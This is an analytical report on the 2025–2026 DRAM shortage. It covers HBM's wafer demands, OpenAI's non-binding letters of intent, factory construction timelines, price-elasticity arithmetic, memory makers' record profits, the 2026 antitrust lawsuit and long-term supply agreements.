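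HBM needs more silicon per bit than other DRAM, so data centres take a larger share of wafers than of bits. Suppose HBM accounts for 10 of TrendForce's 51 percentage points and needs three times as much silicon per bit as other DRAM. HBM and server modules would then use about 59% of the wafers. The LPDDR in Nvidia's servers would add to that share because it is neither HBM nor a conventional server module. Data centres' share of spending is probably even higher, because HBM and server modules cost more per bit than most other DRAM.

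Data centres seem to take a little over half of DRAM bits and perhaps 60% of the silicon used to make it. The 70% figure could be right as a share of sales, but it looks high as a share of physical output.

None of these numbers is the share that goes to AI, because data centres and server modules are also used for email, banking and online shops. It is also becoming harder to say which servers are for AI, as AI agents use ordinary servers too.

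### OpenAI's letters of intent

In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix that mentioned a very large number of wafers but left the actual orders for later. The best-known claim about AI's demand for memory, that OpenAI bought 40% of the world's DRAM, is therefore false.

The letters were part of Stargate, a data centre programme that OpenAI is developing with Oracle and SoftBank. DIGITIMES put the expected investment at up to $500 billion by 2029. The number in all the announcements was 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but the three companies described it differently:

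- OpenAI (2025) wrote that Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production, "targeting" 900,000 wafer starts a month.
- SK Group (2025), SK hynix's parent, described it as OpenAI's possible demand for HBM, "up to" that amount. SK hynix would set up production capable of meeting it, and later talks would settle the volumes and arrangements.
- Samsung (2025) called it OpenAI's projected demand for memory and promised only to "contribute toward" meeting it.

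None of the announcements gave a price, a delivery schedule or a minimum purchase. Neither OpenAI nor the memory makers had publicly committed to a particular quantity. Even so, CSIS later wrote that OpenAI had reportedly "secured agreements" for the wafers, and Burch wrote that it had "contracted" them.

The 40% figure came from press reports that TrendForce (2025) summarised the next day. It implies world production of about 2.25 million wafers a month. Burch estimates that Samsung and SK hynix together could process about 1.3 million a month in February 2026, so OpenAI's full amount would have taken nearly 70% of their capacity. If the wafers were all for HBM, the industry could not have supplied them all, since SK Group put the amount at more than double the industry's HBM capacity.

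Burch reports that Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, said in October 2025 that OpenAI wanted the 900,000 wafers in 2029. The 40% figure therefore seems to compare the most OpenAI might want in 2029 with what the world could make in 2025.

Burch nonetheless argues that OpenAI may be buying more memory than it needs, possibly to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. Burch starts from a figure of 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, and estimates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate system would have about 3 million GB200 boards and need only about 3 million wafers.

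The estimate contains an arithmetic problem, because Burch also says each board takes about half a wafer, which would make the total 1.5 million. Correcting this would increase the apparent surplus. But the surplus exists only if OpenAI is buying 10.8 million wafers a year, and it has announced no such purchase, so the calculation is not evidence of hoarding.

Burch says that news of the letters pushed prices up further, which is plausible because buyers who expect a shortage tend to order early. The news cannot have started the rise, because spot prices had been climbing since early September 2025, a month before the announcement.

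Some cooperation had followed by late 2026, though far below the headline number. Samsung is reportedly supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026). OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom, an American chip designer, and unveiled it in June. The head of OpenAI's Korean office said the company was working with Samsung on later chips but didn't specify Samsung's role.

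Other buyers announced larger and more definite deals. In July 2026, South Korea's government presented five-year agreements worth $950 billion, according to Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026). SK hynix was to supply $750 billion of memory to Nvidia and other companies. Samsung and Broadcom signed a $200 billion memorandum covering both memory and chip manufacturing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the talks, but the reports did not name OpenAI as a buyer. Some of Broadcom's memory could still end up in chips it designs for OpenAI.

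송 reports that Kim described these agreements as a kind of long-term purchase contract that gave the Korean companies firm advance orders. The companies were more cautious. NVIDIA (2026) announced "plans" with SK Group for an initiative of more than $500 billion that includes a data centre as well as memory. The July deals therefore look firmer than OpenAI's letters, but it is unclear how much of the $950 billion the buyers must spend.

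Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met executives from Samsung and SK hynix. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported on 6 November that neither company had announced a new supply deal. More than a year after the letters, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the 900,000 wafers as a production target rather than a binding order.

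By then there was much less memory left to reserve. Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027, and SK hynix said its production was effectively accounted for through 2029, though that included volumes still under negotiation. Kim Ki-tae, SK hynix's head of HBM sales, said customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. Some of that demand may not be real, since buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough.

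## Why can memory makers not quickly produce more?

Memory makers are producing more, but much less than their customers want. In June 2026, Micron expected the industry to ship a little over 20% more DRAM bits that year than in 2025, according to a transcript, *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). It later forecast growth of just over 20% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). These rates exceed the annual demand growth of about 15% that Micron expected in March 2024, according to its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024).

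By late November 2026, customers were receiving about half the DRAM they asked for, according to an estimate by Kota Nosaka, the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, in EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. The real gap is probably smaller, since some of those requests are inflated. TrendForce estimated in July that supply would fall only 1–2% short of demand in 2026, but that probably leaves out buyers who have already given up because of the price.

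Output cannot grow much faster for now because existing factories have little spare room and new ones take years to build. The growth of HBM makes the problem worse.

### How HBM uses up wafers

HBM takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. Micron gave this ratio in March 2024, comparing HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, with DDR5 made by the same process.

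Part of the reason is that an HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity. Its vertical connections run through thousands of tiny metal-filled holes, which take up space that could have held memory cells. The circuits for its many data lines also take up space. Micron makes its HBM from three kinds of wafer: one for chips with the vertical connections, one for the thicker chip at the top of the stack, which does not need them, and one for the base chip.

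Makers also lose chips in stacking, because one bad chip or joint can ruin a whole stack. If a maker added each chip without a fault 98% of the time, only 78% of 12-chip stacks would work (0.98 to the 12th power), and 72% of 16-chip stacks. Each failed stack may waste a dozen or more chips that worked on their own.

Micron did not break down the ratio. It would be three if, for example, HBM needed twice the chip area per bit and makers lost a third of the chips before completing the stacks.

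Suppose a company processes 100,000 wafers a month, all for conventional DRAM, and then moves 10,000 of them to HBM. Its conventional output falls by 10%. The HBM wafers yield only as many bits as 3,333 conventional wafers would, so the company's total output falls by about 6.7%, to the equivalent of 93,333 conventional wafers, even though it still processes 100,000 wafers a month.

The ratio is rising with each generation of HBM, according to Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of global operations, who put it at more than three (S&P Global, 2026). Another Micron executive, Sumit Sadana, said in August 2026 that it would be nearly four by HBM4E, the generation due in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). The ratio for HBM4 should therefore be between three and four. At a ratio of four, the company in the example would lose 7.5% of its total bits.

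AI processors now come with a lot of memory. At the Hot Chips conference in August, a Micron engineer described a new package with two AI processors and eight 12-chip stacks of HBM4 memory. Memory makes up about 90% of the silicon area in that package, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026).

All these ratios come from Micron, which benefits if investors believe that the technology itself keeps supply short. Samsung's and SK hynix's ratios may differ somewhat. But a separate cost estimate makes a ratio of about three plausible. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by the analyst mkwsemiconductors, estimates that HBM3 costs 3.5 to 4 times as much as DDR5. Stacking and testing account for some of the difference, and extra silicon could well explain most of the rest.

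The same analyst estimates that HBM's share of DRAM bits will rise from 11% to about 20% over four years. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, 11% of bits takes about 27% of the wafers. If HBM reached 20% of bits and needed four times as many wafers per bit, it would take half of the wafers. Makers would then have to process about 31% more wafers to produce the same total number of bits.

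### Getting more from existing factories

Makers can increase output without a new building by moving to a manufacturing process with smaller memory cells. Micron's newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, is about 30% denser than the previous one, according to *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*, a post on the technology blog Borecraft.

The change reduces output at first. Engineers have to take part of a production line out of service, replace or adjust its machines, and process test wafers until the results are good enough. Even then, more chips fail than on a mature line. In late 2025, only 50–70% of the chips on Samsung's newest DRAM process worked, compared with the usual 80%, according to Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD*.

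Suppose a wafer used to hold 100 chips, of which 80 worked, and the new process fits 130 chips of the same capacity. If half of them work, the wafer yields 65 good chips, fewer than before. If 80% work, it yields 104. The new process produces more than the old one only once about 62% work, and the maker also has to recover the output it lost while the line was idle.

Finer processes also need more steps and therefore more machines, so the same floor space can often handle fewer wafers. Micron expected to end its 2024 financial year with over 10% less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak, because it had reused older machines for newer processes. It thought its competitors had lost capacity in the same way. The industry was recovering from a glut and had little reason to replace that capacity, so some floor space that makers could have used in 2026 was left empty or never built.

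Each new process also adds fewer bits than earlier ones did, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors on the June call. Micron plans to start mass production on its next process in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets*. If early yields are as low as Samsung's were, the new process will add little to supply before 2028.

Makers can get smaller gains in output by running existing lines differently. According to TrendForce, they are switching lines between products less often, because production stops or slows at each switch. This increases total output but makes it harder to respond when customers need a different type of memory.

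Samsung has also converted NAND factories to DRAM. Lillian Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that, by the end of July 2026, Samsung had shut down an older NAND line at its Hwaseong campus and moved the equipment out. General-purpose DRAM capacity should rise by about 15% by the end of the year, according to the report, though it is unclear whether that figure covers Hwaseong alone or all of Samsung. Such conversions are much quicker than building a factory, but they reduce the supply of flash storage, which is also scarce.

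Cleanroom space, the filtered, dust-free area where chipmaking machines stand, limits all these measures. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) reported that in November 2025 only Samsung and SK hynix had room to add production lines, and not many. Micron had to wait for its new factory in Idaho. TrendForce expected DRAM makers to invest $61.3 billion in 2026, 14% more than in 2025, but thought the increase would hardly affect that year's output.

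Spending has since risen faster than forecast. TrendForce had expected Micron to invest $13.5 billion in all of 2026, but Micron spent $7.1 billion in the quarter that ended in May alone. Past losses gave memory makers reason to be cautious about investing, but in 2026 even a company with plenty of money could not buy a cleanroom that was ready to use.

### How long a new factory takes

A new memory factory, or "fab", costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start operating, according to CSIS. The table gives rough times for each stage. Some stages overlap, so the total time is usually less than the sum of the stages.

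| Stage | Typical time |
| --- | --- |
| Permits, site preparation, power and water | 1–3 years |
| Building and cleanroom | 1½–2½ years |
| Installing and adjusting the first machines | 6–12 months |
| Trial production and customers' approval | 3–9 months |
| Processing a wafer from start to finish | About 3 months, plus testing and packaging |

The early stages of building a factory depend heavily on governments and utilities. Samsung wants to open its first factory in Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2029. That puts pressure on South Korea to prepare the site and provide power and water sooner (Wang, 2026, *Samsung targets 2029 Yongin fab opening as infrastructure timetable tightens*). On Micron's June call, Mehrotra also said that slow permits and a shortage of skilled construction workers were holding back new factories around the world.

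At Micron's Hiroshima site, where the company already makes chips, the building stage of an expansion is expected to take two years or more. Micron had broken ground on a new cleanroom there by July 2026 and planned to move machines in during the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026).

Samsung is further along with P5, a new factory at its Pyeongtaek campus. In July 2026, the frame was still going up while Samsung chose equipment suppliers for the first production line, according to *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026). The equipment was expected to cost more than 10 trillion won, or roughly $7 billion.

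Suppliers for Samsung's P5 plant in Pyeongtaek announced contracts for cleanroom equipment in July, piping in September and electrical work in October. A December contract is thought to be for the system that delivers chemicals to the machines, according to *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026). Samsung also ordered a tunnel for power cables outside the site. It has been discussing with suppliers whether to bring in the main machines in May or June 2027 instead of July or August. Even then, the machines would arrive close to a year after the building's frame.

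After the machines are installed, engineers have to get consistent results from every machine, then make trial chips and send them to customers. Large customers will not put a new factory's memory in their servers until they have tested it. Wafers are also slow to make because each goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order. HBM takes even longer because its chips have to be stacked and put through extra tests.

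Buying an existing building saves time, though perhaps less than expected. Micron acquired a site in Tongluo, Taiwan, that already had about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom. In June 2026, it still expected meaningful shipments from the site to be about a year away, in mid-2027, although this was about three months earlier than it had first planned.

### The main expansions

The next table lists the largest projects and the latest date for each. A date may refer to the arrival of machines, the first finished wafers or the first significant shipments, which can be many months apart.

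| Company and site | Project | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, Hwaseong | DRAM in place of older NAND lines | Expansion through the end of 2026 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P4 | Small increase in wafer capacity | 2026 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | First production line | Main machines arrive May–June 2027, if Samsung's faster plan holds |
| Samsung, Yongin | First factory | Opens in 2029 |
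| SK hynix, Cheongju M15X | More HBM4 capacity | 2026 |
| SK hynix, Yongin | First factory | Machines arrive from the first quarter of 2027 |
| Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging | Meaningful contribution from the first half of 2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo | Existing cleanroom | Meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Idaho | First new factory | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Idaho | Second new factory | First wafers in late 2028 |
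| Micron, Hiroshima | New cleanroom | Machines arrive in the second half of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | First factory | First wafers in 2030 |

The Samsung P4 and SK hynix M15X entries come from TrendForce's November 2025 forecast, and the date for SK hynix's Yongin factory comes from 박. SK hynix began ordering some of the main machines for Yongin in October 2026.

Companies have brought several of these dates forward during the shortage. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho in the second half of 2027, slightly later than it does now. Samsung's Yongin factory is one to two years ahead of its original schedule, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). But companies have saved only a few months on the factories closest to completion.

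Evertiq reported in October that production at Hiroshima would begin in the second half of 2028, but EconoTimes reported in late November that the machines would arrive in that same half-year. Both could be true if the machines arrive early in that period and the work goes smoothly. Since a wafer alone takes about three months to make, Hiroshima is unlikely to add much to supply before 2029.

Micron's New York factory will start production even later. Micron broke ground in January 2026, and the first wafer will come at least four years after that. The factory is part of a plan to spend more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035 (Joseph Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). Micron's long-term goal is to make 40% of its DRAM in the country. Most of the planned spending will come too late to affect the present shortage.

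On 30 July 2026, TrendForce expected that new factories would not add meaningful output until the second half of 2027, because it takes time to build them, install machines and prepare raw materials. It did not expect them to add a substantial amount until 2028. Micron's executives also think meaningful new supply may not arrive before 2028, according to Liang's *Micron* (2026).

The dates in the table support this view. The first wafers from Idaho, due in mid-2027, could become small quantities of chips for sale by the end of that year. P5 and SK hynix's Yongin factory should have chips for sale around the same time or in early 2028, depending on how long installation takes.

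Supply may not surge even in 2028. Micron forecasts that the industry's supply of DRAM bits will grow about as fast in 2028 as in 2027, despite the new factories. One likely reason is that HBM will take a larger share of wafers and need even more of them per bit, compared with ordinary DRAM, than it does now. Each move to a finer process also adds fewer bits per wafer than earlier moves did, so makers need some of the new factory space just to maintain their usual growth. China's CXMT is also expanding, which will add some supply from outside the big three.

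### Packaging, materials and equipment

Producing more HBM requires capacity to stack and package the chips, as well as factories to make them. Micron's Singapore plant is meant to ease the shortage of stacking and packaging capacity from early 2027. In late 2026, packaging and testing capacity was also short for ordinary server modules.

Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. Micron uses EUV for its 1-gamma process, plans to rely on it more in later ones, and has signed a multiyear supply agreement with ASML. On the June call, Mehrotra said that the second cleanroom Micron is building at Tongluo will accommodate EUV machines. This suggests that the existing cleanroom there may not be suitable for them, and that using an empty cleanroom is not always a substitute for building a new one.

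Many of the new factories will also need their machines at about the same time. Samsung's P5, SK hynix's first Yongin factory and Micron's sites in Idaho and Tongluo are all due to install machines or begin production in the first half of 2027 or soon after. The three companies share many suppliers, so a delay at one supplier could hold up several factories. There is no sign so far that this has happened on a large scale.

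Glass cloth, a fabric of very fine glass fibres, has also been scarce. It strengthens the thin boards that chips sit on inside their packages. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki makes most of the high-grade cloth and has not kept up with demand. By January 2026, Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia and AMD were competing for this cloth. Memory packages use similar boards, but it is hard to tell how much the shortage has reduced DRAM output, if at all. It has probably affected AI processors more, because they need larger and more complex boards.

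Trade restrictions have also closed off a source of used equipment. Samsung and SK hynix used to sell old chipmaking machines second-hand, and Chinese companies were keen buyers. The two firms stopped selling to China because they feared a backlash from the US government. CXMT has kept growing, so the claim in some accounts that this capped Chinese memory production seems too strong. Old machines are most useful for making older types of chip, so any lost output was probably in products such as DDR4 rather than in HBM or the newest DDR5.

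## Are memory makers holding supply back?

In July 2026, TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply would fall only 1–2% short of demand that year. Yet by the summer most DRAM cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. The shortfall seems too small to explain that increase. A group of American buyers is suing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, alleging that they agreed to keep memory scarce.

### How a small shortfall can go with a large price rise

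In the short run, buyers cut memory purchases very little when prices rise. A server does not work without memory, and a cloud company that has paid tens of thousands of dollars for an AI chip will pay a lot for memory rather than leave the chip idle. A laptop brand can fit 8 GB instead of 16 GB, but changing a design takes time.

The price elasticity of demand measures how much the quantity buyers want changes when the price changes. At an elasticity of 0.15, a 1% rise in price reduces that quantity by about 0.15%.

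Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that at the old price buyers want 120 units of memory, but makers can produce only 100, so demand exceeds supply by 20%. The price has to rise until buyers have given up 20 units. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the new price is the old one multiplied by:

(demand at the old price ÷ supply)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.15, the price rises to about 3.4 times its old level, compared with only about 1.4 times with an elasticity of 0.5. The same physical shortage therefore raises the price much more when buyers find it harder to do without memory.

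At the new price, buyers want 100 units and makers supply 100. An analyst measuring the market then would find no shortfall, although buyers had given up a sixth of what they originally wanted. TrendForce's 1–2% figure probably also measures the shortfall after prices have risen. Some gap remains because contract prices change only every few weeks or months and price ceilings protect some large customers.

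The formula can also be used to estimate excess demand from the rise in prices. Going by Counterpoint's figures, the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 was about 4.5 times what it was a year before. At an elasticity of 0.15, a 2% excess of demand over supply at the old price would have raised prices by only 14%. For prices to reach 4.5 times their old level, the excess would have to be about 25%. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand at the old price would have to be more than double the supply.

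The elasticity is uncertain, and it surely differs between a cloud company and a maker of cheap phones. But an original gap of 25% or more is much more plausible than one of 2%. TrendForce expects even the remaining gap to widen in 2027.

### Record profits and a criminal past

Memory makers have profited greatly from the shortage. Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion), nearly nine times that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Almost all of it came from the chip division, which made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on sales of 147.1 trillion won, a margin of 72%. Samsung's phone, television and appliance businesses together lost 0.8 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*.

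SK hynix had an even higher margin of 80%, with an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). TrendForce's revenue and market share estimates put Micron's DRAM sales at about $40 billion for the same quarter, more than in its entire 2025 financial year.

Profits like these show that memory makers benefit from the shortage, but not who caused it, since any company with a fixed amount to sell earns more when customers bid against each other. How the companies use the money is slightly better evidence. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*. A critic could fairly ask why it does not spend more of that on factories, and part of the reason is the shortage of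 finished cleanrooms.

The shortage is partly the result of memory makers' earlier caution. SK hynix and Micron announced production cuts within three weeks of each other in late 2022, and Samsung followed on 7 April 2023. All three were losing money, so each had an obvious reason to produce less and to invest cautiously afterwards.

The industry's history of price fixing makes buyers less willing to accept that explanation. Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. Samsung was fined $300 million, Hynix $185 million and Infineon $160 million. In 2010, the European Commission fined nine manufacturers a total of more than €331 million over the same cartel.

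TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) wrongly lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty. Micron took part in the cartel but gave evidence against it and was not fined, although one of its sales managers pleaded guilty to obstructing the American investigation.

DRAM prices nearly tripled between June 2016 and January 2018, and buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, alleging that they had agreed to limit supply. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in March 2022 because the buyers had not offered enough facts to make a conspiracy plausible.

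### The 2026 lawsuit

On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five states sued the same three companies in federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. Such an agreement would break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. A company that limits its output independently does not break that law, even if it does so after watching its rivals. The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement, so they have to point to behaviour that is hard to explain without one.

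The companies asked the court to dismiss the suit as "essentially a repackaged version" of the one that failed in 2022 (Vickers, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*). Judge Noël Wise refused on 14 November. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they make an agreement among the companies plausible. The ruling does not mean that the companies are guilty (Tom's Hardware, *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*).

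The table summarises the judge's view of each allegation, based on LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
| --- | --- |
| All three companies began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | Strongly supports the claim |
| All three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making mainstream DDR4 | Supports it |
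| They locked in long-term HBM sales and did not expand conventional output despite record prices, while Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial | Supports it |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants | Supports it |
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Not enough alone, because HBM was already more profitable |
| They cut back DDR3, an older standard | Set aside, because Micron kept making it |
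| They made similar statements to investors | Does not distinguish the case from the one that failed |
| They met at trade conferences | Not relied on, because past rulings give such meetings almost no weight |

The most interesting evidence is the questions the companies asked customers. According to TechSpot, they asked how buyers planned to use the DRAM they were ordering. The companies attributed the questions to booming AI demand, but the judge replied that the AI boom had begun years before January 2026. However, the shortage of ordinary DRAM had begun only a few months before then, so three suppliers who all suspected their customers of over-ordering could well have started checking at about the same time. That would explain the timing better than it would explain why the questions were nearly identical.

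The closure of Crucial is weaker evidence of a plot to cut supply. Closing a brand frees chips for other customers without reducing the number a company makes, and data centres were more profitable customers when Micron announced the closure in December 2025. The plaintiffs also say that Samsung and SK hynix refused long-term agreements with major buyers of conventional DRAM, but both companies have since signed many such agreements with their largest customers.

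Delayed factories would matter more because they directly reduce later output. A decision to stop building after prices had risen sharply would need a much better explanation than one made in 2023, which would have been ordinary caution.

On DDR4, the companies argued they feared Chinese competition, but the judge noted that this was not in the complaint, the document she had to assess. They can present evidence for this argument later. Their formal answers are due on 7 December 2026, and the judge scheduled the first case management conference for 12 January 2027. If the case continues, the plaintiffs should be able to demand internal documents, which could settle questions that price and output data cannot.

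On 15 July 2026, South Korean prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas in a criminal investigation into alleged price-fixing of the small chips that connect processors to memory, according to *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas* (Hsiao, 2026). The prosecutors did not target the memory makers.

### Why makers might hold back without an agreement

According to TechSpot, one of the plaintiffs' main arguments is that in a competitive market, at least one maker would have raised output to profit from the high prices. That is less certain when there are only three large makers.

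Suppose three equal makers supply the whole market, and one of them produces 10% more. Total supply rises by about 3.3%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.15, the price falls by about 20%, and the expanding maker's revenue falls by 12%, even before it pays for the extra production. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price falls by only 6%, and that maker's revenue rises by 3%.

When higher prices barely reduce demand, each large memory maker can gain by limiting its output, even without coordinating with the others. This harms customers much as a cartel would, but the law treats it differently. Makers have less incentive to hold back on new factories, which take years to build. By the time a factory would open, customers have had time to adapt, and a maker that had not expanded would have lost business to rivals, including China's CXMT.

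Memory makers also risk building too much. A factory ordered now may open during a slump like the one in 2023, and makers cannot know how long cloud companies will keep spending at the current rate.

Jim Handy, a semiconductor analyst at Objective Analysis, defended the makers in October 2026 after Elon Musk criticised Samsung's and SK hynix's prices. Handy said that a supplier who charged less than its competitors would quickly sell out to the first buyers and have nothing left for the rest (Lee, 2026, *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing*). This is a good response to the complaint that makers charge too much for the chips they have, but it doesn't address the lawsuit, which is about why they don't have more chips.

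The makers' recent plans suggest that they are not holding supply back. In late June 2026, South Korea's government, Samsung and SK hynix announced an 800 trillion won expansion. *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure* (Lin, 2026) described it as the country's largest-ever semiconductor plan. SK hynix expects to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026, and Samsung and Micron have moved up the schedules for some of their factories.

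These sums look less dramatic next to the makers' profits. The 800 trillion won will pay for four new factories over 15 years, according to Huxiu's *韩国发财，美国翻脸* (2026). Spread evenly, that is 53 trillion won a year for the two companies together, which is less than SK hynix alone earned in the third quarter of 2026. The plan is evidence against the idea that the makers want to keep capacity where it is. But it came well after prices took off, so it doesn't rule out that they held back supply earlier.

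Physical limits seem enough to explain why output could not jump in 2026, and ordinary caution among memory makers could explain why those limits were so tight. A secret agreement to hold back supply is possible, but the public evidence can be explained without one.

### Hoarding and double ordering

Buyers may also have made the shortage worse. A company that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of its order has a reason to ask for 200. It might also order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel one order later. Both tactics make demand look larger than it is without using any more memory, and this strengthens the makers' bargaining position.

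Buyers who fear a shortage can do much to create one by hoarding, because the chips they store in warehouses are no longer available to others. If buyers together added an extra month's worth of memory to their stocks over a year, they would raise that year's demand by about 8%. At an elasticity of 0.15, that would push prices up by about 70%.

Hoarding adds to demand only while stocks are growing. If companies start using what they have stored, demand falls below what it would otherwise be. Hoarding could therefore explain the benchmark DDR4 chip's nineteen months of price rises only if buyers kept adding to their stocks. But TrendForce found that large PC brands were running their stocks down in early 2026.

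TechSpot reports that many of Nvidia's data centre chips, each of which contains HBM, are lying unused in warehouses. It does not say how many, but if the number is large, part of the industry's HBM output has gone into equipment that nobody is using yet.

Hoarding probably made the first price rises steeper, but the growth of data centres explains a shortage that has lasted more than a year much better than hoarding or double ordering does. But if buyers hold large hidden stocks, the eventual fall in prices could be sudden.

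### How long-term agreements work

The long-term agreements that large customers are signing usually last three to five years, according to *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, an investigation by the hardware review site Gamers Nexus (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026). SK hynix's agreements normally last five years, and the company is discussing longer terms with some customers.

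A typical agreement reserves a quantity of memory for each year and may limit how far the price can move. If the floor is $10 and the ceiling is $20, the customer pays the market price as long as it stays between them. The customer pays $20 if the market price rises to $30, and $10 if it falls to $5. The customer gives up prices below the floor in the next slump in return for protection from prices above the ceiling during the shortage. SK hynix says its prices follow the market within an agreed range.

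A price floor protects the maker only if the customer must also buy a minimum quantity. Otherwise the customer can order less when memory is cheaper elsewhere. Some agreements therefore require the customer to pay part of the bill in advance, which the maker deducts from later invoices. Prepayment gives the maker cash for new factories and makes it expensive for the customer to back out. It also discourages double ordering, since few companies would put down large deposits for chips they do not need.

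The table gives the companies' own figures from their latest statements in summer and autumn 2026. SanDisk and Kioxia make NAND flash rather than DRAM.

| Company | Agreements | Share of supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | Signed with its five largest data centre customers; in final talks with five more | Plans to commit about 60–70% of total capacity |
| SK hynix | 14 customers, including large cloud companies | More than 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
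| Micron | 16 agreements | 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND |
| SanDisk | Number not given | 50% of bits in 2027 and 67% in 2028 |
| Kioxia | "Key customers" | Aims for 50% of volume in 2028 |

The makers have named few of these customers. Burke and colleagues think Nvidia is almost certainly one of them, and the deals announced in South Korea in July make that very likely. Burke and colleagues also write that manufacturers are giving 50–70% of their output to their 5 to 16 largest customers. That range matches Samsung's plans and SK hynix's contracts, but it is too high for Micron so far. Micron expects the agreements to cover half or more of its revenue once it has completed them.

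### Do the agreements end boom and bust at small buyers' expense?

Burke and colleagues argue that the makers have found a way to end the industry's cycle of booms and busts, and that consumers will never again get the cheap memory that comes with a slump. Samsung has described a similar aim in kinder terms, telling investors that it hoped to make its business more stable by relying less on fluctuating consumer demand.

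The agreements don't reduce the total amount of memory, but they leave less for small buyers while the shortage lasts. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) says the imbalance between supply and demand will get worse in 2027 as makers sign more agreements. Module makers such as Team Group, which sell to shops and smaller companies, are already affected. Burke and colleagues add that small businesses that cannot afford new servers have to rent from the cloud companies, which have these agreements.

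As another invented example, suppose makers produce 100 units, 60 of which go to customers with agreements, and the elasticity is 0.15. Output then falls by 5 units. If all buyers shared the loss, prices would rise by about 41%. But if the contract customers still receive their 60 units, the other buyers get 35 units instead of 40, and the price they pay rises by about 140%.

The same thing happens in reverse when there is too much memory. If output rises by 5 units and the contract customers don't buy any more, the other buyers must absorb the whole increase. The price they pay falls by about 54%, compared with 28% if the whole market shared the surplus. The agreements would then make prices swing more for small buyers, but those buyers would still have years of low prices.

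Small buyers would lose permanently only if the agreements also prevented gluts. That could happen if makers built no more capacity than their contracts required. But firm orders make it safer to build. *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) reports that SK hynix cites its agreements as one reason for its higher investment. Several makers are expanding at once, as they did before earlier slumps, and the agreements don't cover a large part of their output.

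The contracts may also be renegotiated in a bad slump. A customer paying $10 for memory that its rivals buy for $5 will ask for new terms, and a maker may agree rather than lose a major account for the next decade. TrendForce notes that some cloud companies were already spending more cash than they brought in during 2026. Prepayments and minimum purchases would strengthen the makers' position, but the buyers would also have plenty of bargaining power because so few of them account for so much of the demand.

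## What happened to DDR5 supply?
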